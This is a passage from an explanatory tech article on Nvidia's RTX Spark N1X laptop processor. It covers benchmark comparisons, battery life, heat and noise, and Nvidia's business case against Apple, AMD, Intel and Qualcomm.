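Part of the reason is that the chip uses a two-year-old Arm core design, as Sohail (2026) points out in *RTX Spark Is Apple’s And Qualcomm’s Kryptonite In One Crucial Area*. TSMC makes both N1X and the M5 Pro on 3-nanometre processes, but HotHardware notes that Nvidia uses the slightly older N3E version and Apple the more performance-oriented N3P. Apple also writes its own operating system and can tune it for its chips, while Nvidia has to rely on Microsoft for Windows.

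None of this is a flaw that a driver update could remove, although better drivers may help a little.

### Geekbench and code compilation

In August, results for both versions of N1X appeared in the database of Geekbench, which runs a mix of shorter everyday tasks. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX Spark Geekbench scores just leaked* gives the 20-core chip 2,593 points on one core and 23,424 on all cores. TweakTown reported nearly identical scores of 2,570 and 23,126. Bùi (2026) warned in *Nvidia RTX Spark's 18-core config surfaces on Geekbench* that the chips tested were engineering samples.

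The single-core score looks terrible beside Notebookcheck's results for finished laptops:

| Laptop | Chip | Geekbench 6.6, one core |
|---|---|---|
| MacBook Pro 16 | M5 Max | 4,335 |
| MacBook Pro 16 | M5 Pro | 4,295 |
| MacBook Air 15 | M5 | 4,195 |
| Asus Zenbook A16 | Snapdragon X2 Elite | 3,826 |
| Alienware 16X Aurora | Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | 3,147 |

The M5 Max would be 67% faster than the N1X sample, almost twice its lead in Cinebench. But the HP prototype that leaked in 2025 scored 3,096 on one core under Linux. The M5 Max is only 40% faster than that, which is much closer to its Cinebench lead. Unfinished Windows software or low clock speeds probably slowed the August samples, so a gap of 35 to 40% is more believable.

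The multi-core score is much better, within 2% of the 23,785 that Tom's Guide gives for Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a power-hungry desktop chip. TweakTown put N1X ahead of AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and Intel's Core Ultra 9 275HX, but behind the Snapdragon X2 Elite and Apple's older M4 Pro. In Notebookcheck's comparison, N1X nearly matched Intel's Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus but was almost a third slower than Apple's M5 Pro and M5 Max.

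AMD's chip beats N1X in Cinebench but loses to it in Geekbench, probably because the two programs use the cores differently. Cinebench gives each core its own piece of the picture, which helps AMD's chip because each of its cores can work on two pieces at once. In Geekbench, the cores have to work together on a shared task, so this ability helps less.

Compiling code is a more practical test for the programmers Nvidia hopes to attract. Sohail reported that N1X was 54% faster than Apple's standard M5 in a pre-release test with the Clang compiler. A build that takes ten minutes on the M5 would therefore take six and a half on N1X. N1X also beat the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 but lost to the M5 Pro and Intel's Core Ultra 9 285HX. Digital Citizen's *RTX Spark benchmark gives Nvidia a strong first showing against Apple* placed N1X close to the smaller version of the M5 Pro. But N1X has twice as many cores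 as the M5, so each core contributed only about three quarters as much on average.

### What changed in the finished laptops

The finished laptops have newer drivers than the prototypes, but reviewers found the same pattern. Chiappetta's launch review listed low single-thread scores as a drawback but praised N1X's "strong multi-threaded CPU horsepower". Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI you devs*, found the Surface powerful in multi-core work but slow in single-core work. Barr's Surface, the best version Microsoft sells, had a slower CPU and GPU than a MacBook Pro with the M5 Max.

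Microsoft released an update for performance problems at the start of November, but it does not seem to have put the Surface Laptop Ultra ahead of Apple. In *Surface Laptop Ultra review*, published on 13 November, Hardawar (2026) called the laptop the most powerful Surface yet but concluded that it "still lags behind Apple".

Killian found HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 "underwhelming" in web and office programs, but that doesn't mean it struggles with them. If a web page needs a tenth of a second of work from one N1X core, the M5 Max would do it in about 0.07 seconds, and few people would notice the difference. Hellard makes a similar point about email, which hardly strains a laptop like this. But someone who mostly writes documents would be paying thousands of dollars for cores and graphics that sit idle, and could get a faster response from a basic MacBook Air.

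The 18-core version should feel as fast as the 20-core one in everyday use if its fast cores run at the same speed. It has 10% fewer cores, so it would be up to about 10% slower at compiling or rendering on the CPU.

### 3D rendering

Many 3D programs can render on either the CPU or the GPU. Cinebench's CPU score is a poor guide to GPU rendering speed, where N1X can use its ray tracing cores and CUDA software. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* concluded that Apple wins on the CPU but Nvidia's GPU "just broke my testing charts".

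That is hard to reconcile with Barr's verdict that the M5 Max has the faster GPU. The choice of programs may explain the difference. Software that makes full use of Nvidia's ray tracing hardware could favour the N1X, while the M5 Max has twice the memory bandwidth and should do better in tasks limited by data transfer. The laptops in Tom's Guide's charts may also have been less powerful than those with the M5 Max.

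Fouquin's prototype was slower than the M5 Pro in Cinebench and Blender, a free 3D program. Blender can render on the CPU or the GPU, and TechSpot does not specify which the prototype used, so the Blender result is weak evidence about the GPU.

Memory is a clearer advantage, but only for artists who work on large scenes. A detailed scene can contain tens of gigabytes of shapes and textures, and a GeForce laptop with 8GB of graphics memory has to keep part of it elsewhere or simplify it. An RTX Spark laptop with 64 or 128GB can give the GPU direct access to the whole scene.

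### Video, photos and Adobe's promise

Video editing relies heavily on the GPU and the chip's separate video circuits, so a slow single core matters less than it does in office work. In photo editing, exporting hundreds of pictures can keep all 20 cores busy, and filters can run on the GPU, but opening or saving one large file often depends on a single core.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere Pro, has promised to double the speed of its programs on RTX Spark. Some of the work behind that promise was visible in June, when Windows Central reported on a demonstration of faster rendering and named Premiere Pro as a program that developers could optimise for the chip.

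However, no one seems to have published a measurement of the doubling. A fair test would run the same project on the same laptop with the old and new versions of the program. Comparing an RTX Spark laptop with a MacBook would not isolate the effect of Adobe's work, because the computers also differ.

Even if Adobe succeeds, "twice as fast" may apply only to certain operations. If a film takes ten minutes to export and GPU effects account for half of that time, doubling the speed of the effects would cut the export to seven and a half minutes, which is a third faster overall.

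### Does it keep its speed on battery?

Many powerful Windows laptops slow down when unplugged because the CPU and a separate graphics chip together can need more power than the battery can deliver. In an RTX Spark laptop, the CPU and GPU share a sustained limit of at most 80 watts, which a battery can supply much more easily.

Nvidia's claim that the chip runs equally fast on and off the charger has held up well. Fouquin got identical performance from the prototype either way. Tom's Guide's *I didn’t believe an Nvidia RTX Spark laptop would have the same* describes a test by a reporter who expected to disprove the claim and "was swiftly proven wrong". Barr also praised the Surface's speed on battery, which is consistent with this.

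Tom's Hardware reported that Windows' Balanced power mode usually gave the best results on the prototype. If the finished laptops behave the same way, owners have little reason to choose a more aggressive mode, which may use more energy.

### What "all-day battery life" can mean

NVIDIA advertises RTX Spark as having an "all-day battery form factor". Microsoft also promised all-day battery life for the Surface Laptop Ultra in June, but Notebookcheck pointed out that it gave no details. Microsoft has since become more careful, and its comparison of the two Surface laptops promises all-day battery life for the ordinary Surface Laptop but describes the Ultra as built for "heavier work".

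Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the work:

hours = battery capacity in watt-hours ÷ average power in watts

Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n has a 92.5 watt-hour battery. To last eight hours on a charge, the laptop, including its screen, can use no more than 11.6 watts on average. Lenovo could not make the battery much larger without exceeding the 100 watt-hour limit that airlines generally set for batteries passengers can carry freely.

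Idle power matters most here, since a laptop spends much of an office day waiting for its user. On drivers from November 2025, the Surface prototype used 7 to 8 watts when idle. Nvidia's developer preview drivers raised this to between 12 and 23 watts, depending on the power setting. The table applies these figures to a battery the size of Lenovo's:

| Average power | Situation | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
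| 7.5W | Prototype idle, older drivers | 12.3 hours |
| 12W | Prototype idle, newer drivers, best case | 7.7 hours |
| 23W | Prototype idle, newer drivers, worst case | 4.0 hours |
| 45W | Chip at its lowest laptop limit | 2.1 hours |
| 80W | Chip at its highest laptop limit | 1.2 hours |

The last two rows leave out the power used by the screen and other parts, so the real times would be shorter. N1X can run at full speed or for a long time on battery, but not both at once. Anyone who wants to render a film or run a large AI model for an afternoon will need the charger.

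The prototype's idle figures also show how much drivers can shorten battery life. With the newer drivers, the battery would have lasted less than eight hours even with the laptop idle. Finished laptops use later software, so their idle power may well be lower.

### Why reviewers disagree about the battery

Barr found that the Surface's battery could last a working day, but Tom's Hardware said its battery life "could be better", and Hellard called it mediocre. Chiappetta described the N1X's battery life as decent, while Killian found the HP laptop's mediocre.

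A battery that lasts one working day is good for a gaming laptop but ordinary for an office laptop, and these reviewers had different laptops in mind. Barr compared the Surface's size and weight with those of gaming laptops, many of which last only a few hours. Hellard reviewed it partly as a computer for office workers, who can buy much lighter laptops that run for longer.

The choice of test can matter just as much. Microsoft's *Surface battery testing and estimated performance* describes two methods. In one, the computer plays a 1080p film with screen brightness set to 150 nits. In the other, it visits twelve popular websites in several tabs. An Intel version of the Surface Pro lasts up to 17 hours in the first test but only 11 in the second.

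The Surface Laptop Ultra's mini-LED screen can reach 2,000 nits, so 150 nits is a modest setting. Someone working beside a bright window would choose a higher one. HP's OLED screen also uses more power for white pages than for dark films. Battery figures from two reviews are comparable only if both used the same brightness and task.

### Heat, noise and long jobs

Tom's Hardware complained of "lots of fan noise" from the Surface, while Killian praised HP's laptop for being cool and quiet. The two companies may have set different power limits. A chip running at 45 watts produces 44% less heat than one running at 80, so its fans can turn more slowly. The Surface prototype had a sustained limit of 80 watts, the most Nvidia allows in a laptop. If Microsoft kept that setting, some noise is to be expected.

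Tom's Hardware also blames the cooling for the Surface's weight. The Surface weighs 4.5 pounds, nearly a pound more than several versions of the 14-inch MacBook Pro, although Barr found it slightly lighter than the 16-inch one. HP's laptop is quieter, and lighter than Killian expected of such a machine. This makes a lower power limit more plausible but doesn't prove it, because better fans or a less demanding test could have the same effect.

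A quiet laptop may take longer to finish big jobs. By the cube rule, a render that takes an hour at 80 watts would take about 73 minutes at 45. Dropping from the prototype's short-term limit of 95 watts to its sustained 80 would reduce speed by only about 6%, but the chip would have to slow down further if the cooling couldn't keep up. A test that runs the same job repeatedly is therefore more useful than a single high score for people who render or compile for hours.

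## Why is Nvidia selling PC processors, and against whom?

Even if a tenth of the world's new laptops used an RTX Spark processor, Nvidia would probably earn only about 2% as much from them as from data centres. A stronger motive than revenue is to keep AI developers writing software for CUDA, because that software also needs Nvidia's chips on servers. At current prices, the closest rivals are Apple and AMD, but Qualcomm and Intel have more to lose if Nvidia releases cheaper versions.

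### The first attempt

In 2012, Microsoft built its first tablet, the Surface RT, around Nvidia's Tegra 3, a four-core Arm chip, and Lenovo used the same chip in the Yoga 11, a small convertible laptop. Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the consumer Windows laptop as a market Nvidia "had always left to others".

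Both ran Windows RT, a version of Windows 8 for Arm processors. It looked like ordinary Windows but had no emulator, so it could not run the programs people already owned. Microsoft also did not let other companies release desktop programs for it, even if they recompiled them for Arm. Buyers got Microsoft Office and a new app store with few apps. Meanwhile, tablets with Intel's low-power Atom chips ran the full version of Windows 8.

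In July 2013, Microsoft took a $900 million charge for unsold Surface RTs. It tried again with the Surface 2 and Nvidia's Tegra 4, but stopped making Windows RT devices in early 2015. Nvidia found other uses for Tegra, notably in cars and the Nintendo Switch.

Tegra 3 was slow, but a faster chip would not have run Photoshop either. Tegra 3 also did not support Nvidia's CUDA and could not play the PC games that people bought GeForce cards for, so buyers had no particular reason to prefer it to another company's phone chip.

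### What has changed since

In November 2020, Apple began selling Macs with its own Arm chip, the M1. Apple's emulator, Rosetta 2, ran most existing Mac programs from the first day, so buyers did not have to wait for developers to update them. This showed that a switch to Arm could work if old software kept running.

Microsoft took longer. Windows 11 added emulation for 64-bit x86 programs in 2021, and the Prism emulator followed in 2024. That year, Qualcomm's Snapdragon X laptops also gave developers a better reason to release native Arm versions of their programs.

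Demand for local AI is the newest change and the least certain. After the June unveiling, TechNews' *RTX Spark 超級晶片攻 AI PC，能否改寫市場引關注* (2026) reported that analysts were divided. One view was that Nvidia was betting on demand that was not yet proven, and another was that it could change the market if agents became more common.

### The business case

Huang said in June that Nvidia would "reinvent the PC" with Microsoft. The two companies had worked on the project for roughly three years, so it began around the time of the first rumours in 2023. They argue that agents will become a normal way to use a computer. Agents that run locally need more memory and a faster GPU than most laptops have, which would give people a reason to buy new laptops.

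The PC industry could use such a reason. *RTX Spark rekindles memory shortages, TeamGroup shifts to industrial control* (Han, 2026) reported in June that PC sales had slumped as memory prices rose. Microsoft would also save on data-centre costs when a user's own PC handles a request.

Nvidia's best reason to sell PC processors is CUDA. Many AI developers use MacBooks, and the last version of CUDA for Macs dates from 2019. A developer who writes a program on a Mac may use Apple's software or a framework that works with several makers' chips, which makes it easier to choose a rival's servers later. On an RTX Spark laptop, the developer can use CUDA from the start. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's real protection from competitors is the software, systems and supply chain around its chips, not the chips themselves.

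Even a small effect could matter. If Nvidia earns $700 from each N1X, and one buyer in a thousand persuades an employer to spend an extra $700,000 on Nvidia's servers, that sale brings in as much revenue as the thousand chips. But nobody outside Nvidia can measure how often this happens, and many RTX Spark buyers would have used CUDA anyway, on a GeForce laptop or a rented server.

Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish and download open models, the kind people run on their own PCs. The agreement appears in Nvidia's November results, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own a major source of these models and also sell a chip for running them.

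Some analysts see a third motive in Nvidia's dependence on a few huge customers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing, lists $60.1 billion in quarterly revenue from "hyperscale" customers, the operators of the largest data centres. That is 52% of the total. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, so Nvidia has good reason to look for other buyers. But the PC market is far too small to solve this problem.

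### How much could Nvidia earn?

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Comparing RTX Spark's revenue with those figures requires assuming a price for the chip and a number of sales.

Nvidia does not publish what PC makers pay for N1X. The table assumes $700, about a quarter of the price of the cheapest laptop. It also assumes worldwide sales of 150 million laptops a year, the figure Huang used at his press conference with Intel in September 2025. The calculation is:

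quarterly revenue = computers sold per year × $700 ÷ 4

| RTX Spark computers per year | Compared with all laptops sold | Revenue per quarter | Compared with data centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.7% | $0.18 billion | 0.2% |
| 5 million | 3.3% | $0.88 billion | 0.8% |
| 15 million | 10% | $2.6 billion | 2.4% |
| 150 million | 100% | $26 billion | 24% |

The price is a guess, but doubling it would not change the conclusion. *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue reaches almost $100 billion* (Andreadis, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the previous quarter. That revenue therefore grew by $18.6 billion in three months, seven times what Nvidia would earn per quarter from a tenth of the laptop market.

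Nvidia would gain less than the table shows, because some N1X buyers would otherwise have bought a laptop with a GeForce chip. If half of all N1X buyers would have done so, and Nvidia earns $300 from each GeForce chip, its average gain per N1X falls from $700 to $550.

PCs would also do little to reduce Nvidia's dependence on data centres. Selling 15 million RTX Spark computers a year would lower the data centre share of revenue from 93% to 91%. Because the sums are small, Nvidia can easily afford to keep the project going for years, but it could also drop the project without hurting its results. That is a risk for anyone who expects long-term driver and software support.

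### Apple and AMD

Apple competes with Nvidia for people who buy expensive laptops, but not for orders from Dell or Lenovo, because it does not sell its chips to other companies. Its M5 chips have faster single cores than N1X, and the M5 Max also generates language model answers faster, so Apple has no obvious need to respond on speed. CUDA and PC games are harder for Apple to match, since it controls neither.

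AMD is Nvidia's closest rival in Windows PCs. Its Ryzen AI Max chips also have a large GPU and up to 128GB of unified memory, and they reached the market more than a year earlier. Their x86 cores avoid N1X's compatibility problems. Their weakness is AI software, since fewer programs work well with ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA.

AMD has competed mainly on memory, with up to 192GB for its newer Gorgon Halo chips. In January 2026 it also announced Ryzen AI Halo, a small computer for AI developers that it sells under its own name, as Nvidia does with DGX Spark. AMD may well be the better choice for someone who only wants to run the largest possible model in a popular program such as llama.cpp, but a developer who needs CUDA has to use Nvidia.

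### Intel, both rival and partner

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares. The two companies also agreed to develop PC chips that combine Intel's x86 cores with Nvidia's RTX graphics, connected by NVLink. N1X's main attraction is that it offers Nvidia's GPU and software in the same package as the CPU. The Intel chips would offer this too, without Arm's compatibility problems. Neither company gave a launch date.

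The agreement protects Nvidia if Windows on Arm fails again. It could also make N1X's successors harder to sell, because few people would choose an Arm processor over an equally fast x86 one that runs all their old programs. Huang evidently saw room for both, since he talked about the N1 at the same press conference. With Arm chips, Nvidia controls the whole design apart from MediaTek's share and does not have to split the revenue with Intel.

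For now, Intel is still a competitor. Tech Times reported that Intel's and AMD's shares fell after the June unveiling, but investors may have expected a cheaper product. The same article cites a leaked Morgan Stanley price range of $1,799 to $2,899 for RTX Spark laptops. The cheapest one launched at $2,599, 44% above the bottom of that range, so it is much less of a threat to the ordinary laptops that make up most of Intel's sales.

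### Qualcomm

Qualcomm is no longer the only important chip supplier for Windows on Arm, but it and Nvidia hardly compete on price yet. Laptops with Snapdragon chips can cost well under $1,000. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite has faster single cores than N1X and is better suited to people who want a light laptop for office work, while N1X has a much more powerful GPU.

In the short term, Nvidia's arrival may help Qualcomm. When a publisher adds Arm support to its anti-cheat software or releases a native version of a program for RTX Spark, owners of Snapdragon laptops can often benefit too. A cheaper Nvidia chip would be a more serious problem for Qualcomm, because it lacks Nvidia's following among game developers.

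### Early signs of demand

Two months before the launch, Asus said that the "market response has far exceeded our expectations" (Hunt, 2026, *ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand*). Asus meant orders from shops and other retail partners, not from the public. Shops may order more than they need when they expect a shortage. Without knowing what Asus expected, we cannot tell whether the orders were for thousands of laptops or hundreds of thousands.

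Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on N1X sales. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that everything outside data centres, including PCs, graphics cards and chips for cars, brought in about $8.2 billion in the quarter to 25 October. The previous quarter's figure was $7.2 billion. PC makers buy chips before they sell laptops, so most chip sales for the October launch probably fall in the later quarter. If N1X accounted for the entire $1 billion increase and each chip sold for $700, Nvidia sold about 1.4 million of them.

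The real number is probably much lower, because sales of other products may have grown too. It could be higher only if sales of something else fell or the chip costs less than $700. The number would also count sales to PC makers, so some of the chips could still be in warehouses or unsold laptops.

Nvidia's November results contain no separate sales figure for RTX Spark. The company includes PCs in a larger category, Edge Computing, whose revenue rose 42% in a year, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Its announcement opened with total revenue, data centre revenue and the first shipments of Vera Rubin, its new data centre platform. In August, Andreadis (2026) had already pointed out in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that investors could no longer tell how the gaming business was doing.

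### Is it just an expensive niche?

Starting with expensive laptops is a reasonable way for Nvidia to enter the market, even though few people will pay $2,600 or more for one. Early problems with drivers and games affect fewer people, and those buyers care more about the GPU. Quijano (2026), in *RTX Spark laptops have arrived, aimed at the x86 halo*, places the new machines at the premium end of the market, where a company sells relatively few computers but builds its reputation, and sees more innovation there than there has been for a very long time. The laptops will be a niche product only if cheaper versions do not follow.

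Another complaint is that N1X leaves owners with fewer parts they can replace. The CPU, GPU and memory are all soldered to one board, so a fault in any of them can mean replacing the whole board. This changes little for laptops, since most thin models already have soldered processors and memory. The objection is much stronger for desktops, where people are used to adding memory or a new graphics card after a few years.

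One technical reason for soldering the memory is that fast signals over a 256-bit bus need short, clean connections, which are harder to achieve with sockets. Framework, a company known for repairable computers, soldered the memory in its 2025 desktop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max for the same reason.

The hardest objection to answer is that the best AI models run in data centres and improve as quickly as the ones that fit on a PC. Microsoft's $2,200 upgrade to 128GB of memory would pay for a $20-a-month AI subscription for more than nine years, so the subscription is clearly the better purchase for most people. But someone who would otherwise spend $200 a month on a heavier plan recovers the money in 11 months, if a local model is good enough for the work. Local models also keep improving, so the same PC can do more each year even if it never matches the cloud.

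Nvidia itself has little to fear from this argument. If people stay with cloud models, their requests still often run on Nvidia's chips.

### Successors and cheaper versions

Huang said in June that Nvidia planned an N2X, an N3X and a smaller N1. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is also interim chief executive. The board's chair, Harvey Jones, linked the resignation to a disclosure about personal behaviour, so there is no sign that the board objected to Huang's plans for PCs. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown that it can carry out existing plans without Huang, but has not shown who will decide what comes next.

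A new processor usually takes several years to design, so work on the N1X's successor, the N2X, is probably well advanced, while the N3X would be easier to cancel. Nvidia's November results list a deeper partnership with MediaTek that includes "local computing". This is mildly encouraging because MediaTek designed half of the N1X, and Nvidia would need it, or a replacement, for the next chip.

The N1 matters more for sales than the N1X. If the rumoured specifications are right, it will have fewer CUDA cores than the RTX 5060 Laptop and half the N1X's memory bandwidth. It could then run Qwen3.8-27B at no more than eight tokens per second without speculative decoding. The N1 would therefore be a poor choice for the large models in Nvidia's advertising, but it could still suit a cheaper laptop for games and smaller models.

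Nvidia could improve the N2X's weak single-core speed by licensing a newer Arm core, without needing a breakthrough of its own. Faster memory or a wider bus would help language models more, but a wider bus needs more memory chips and a more complicated circuit board, which would raise the price of an already expensive computer.
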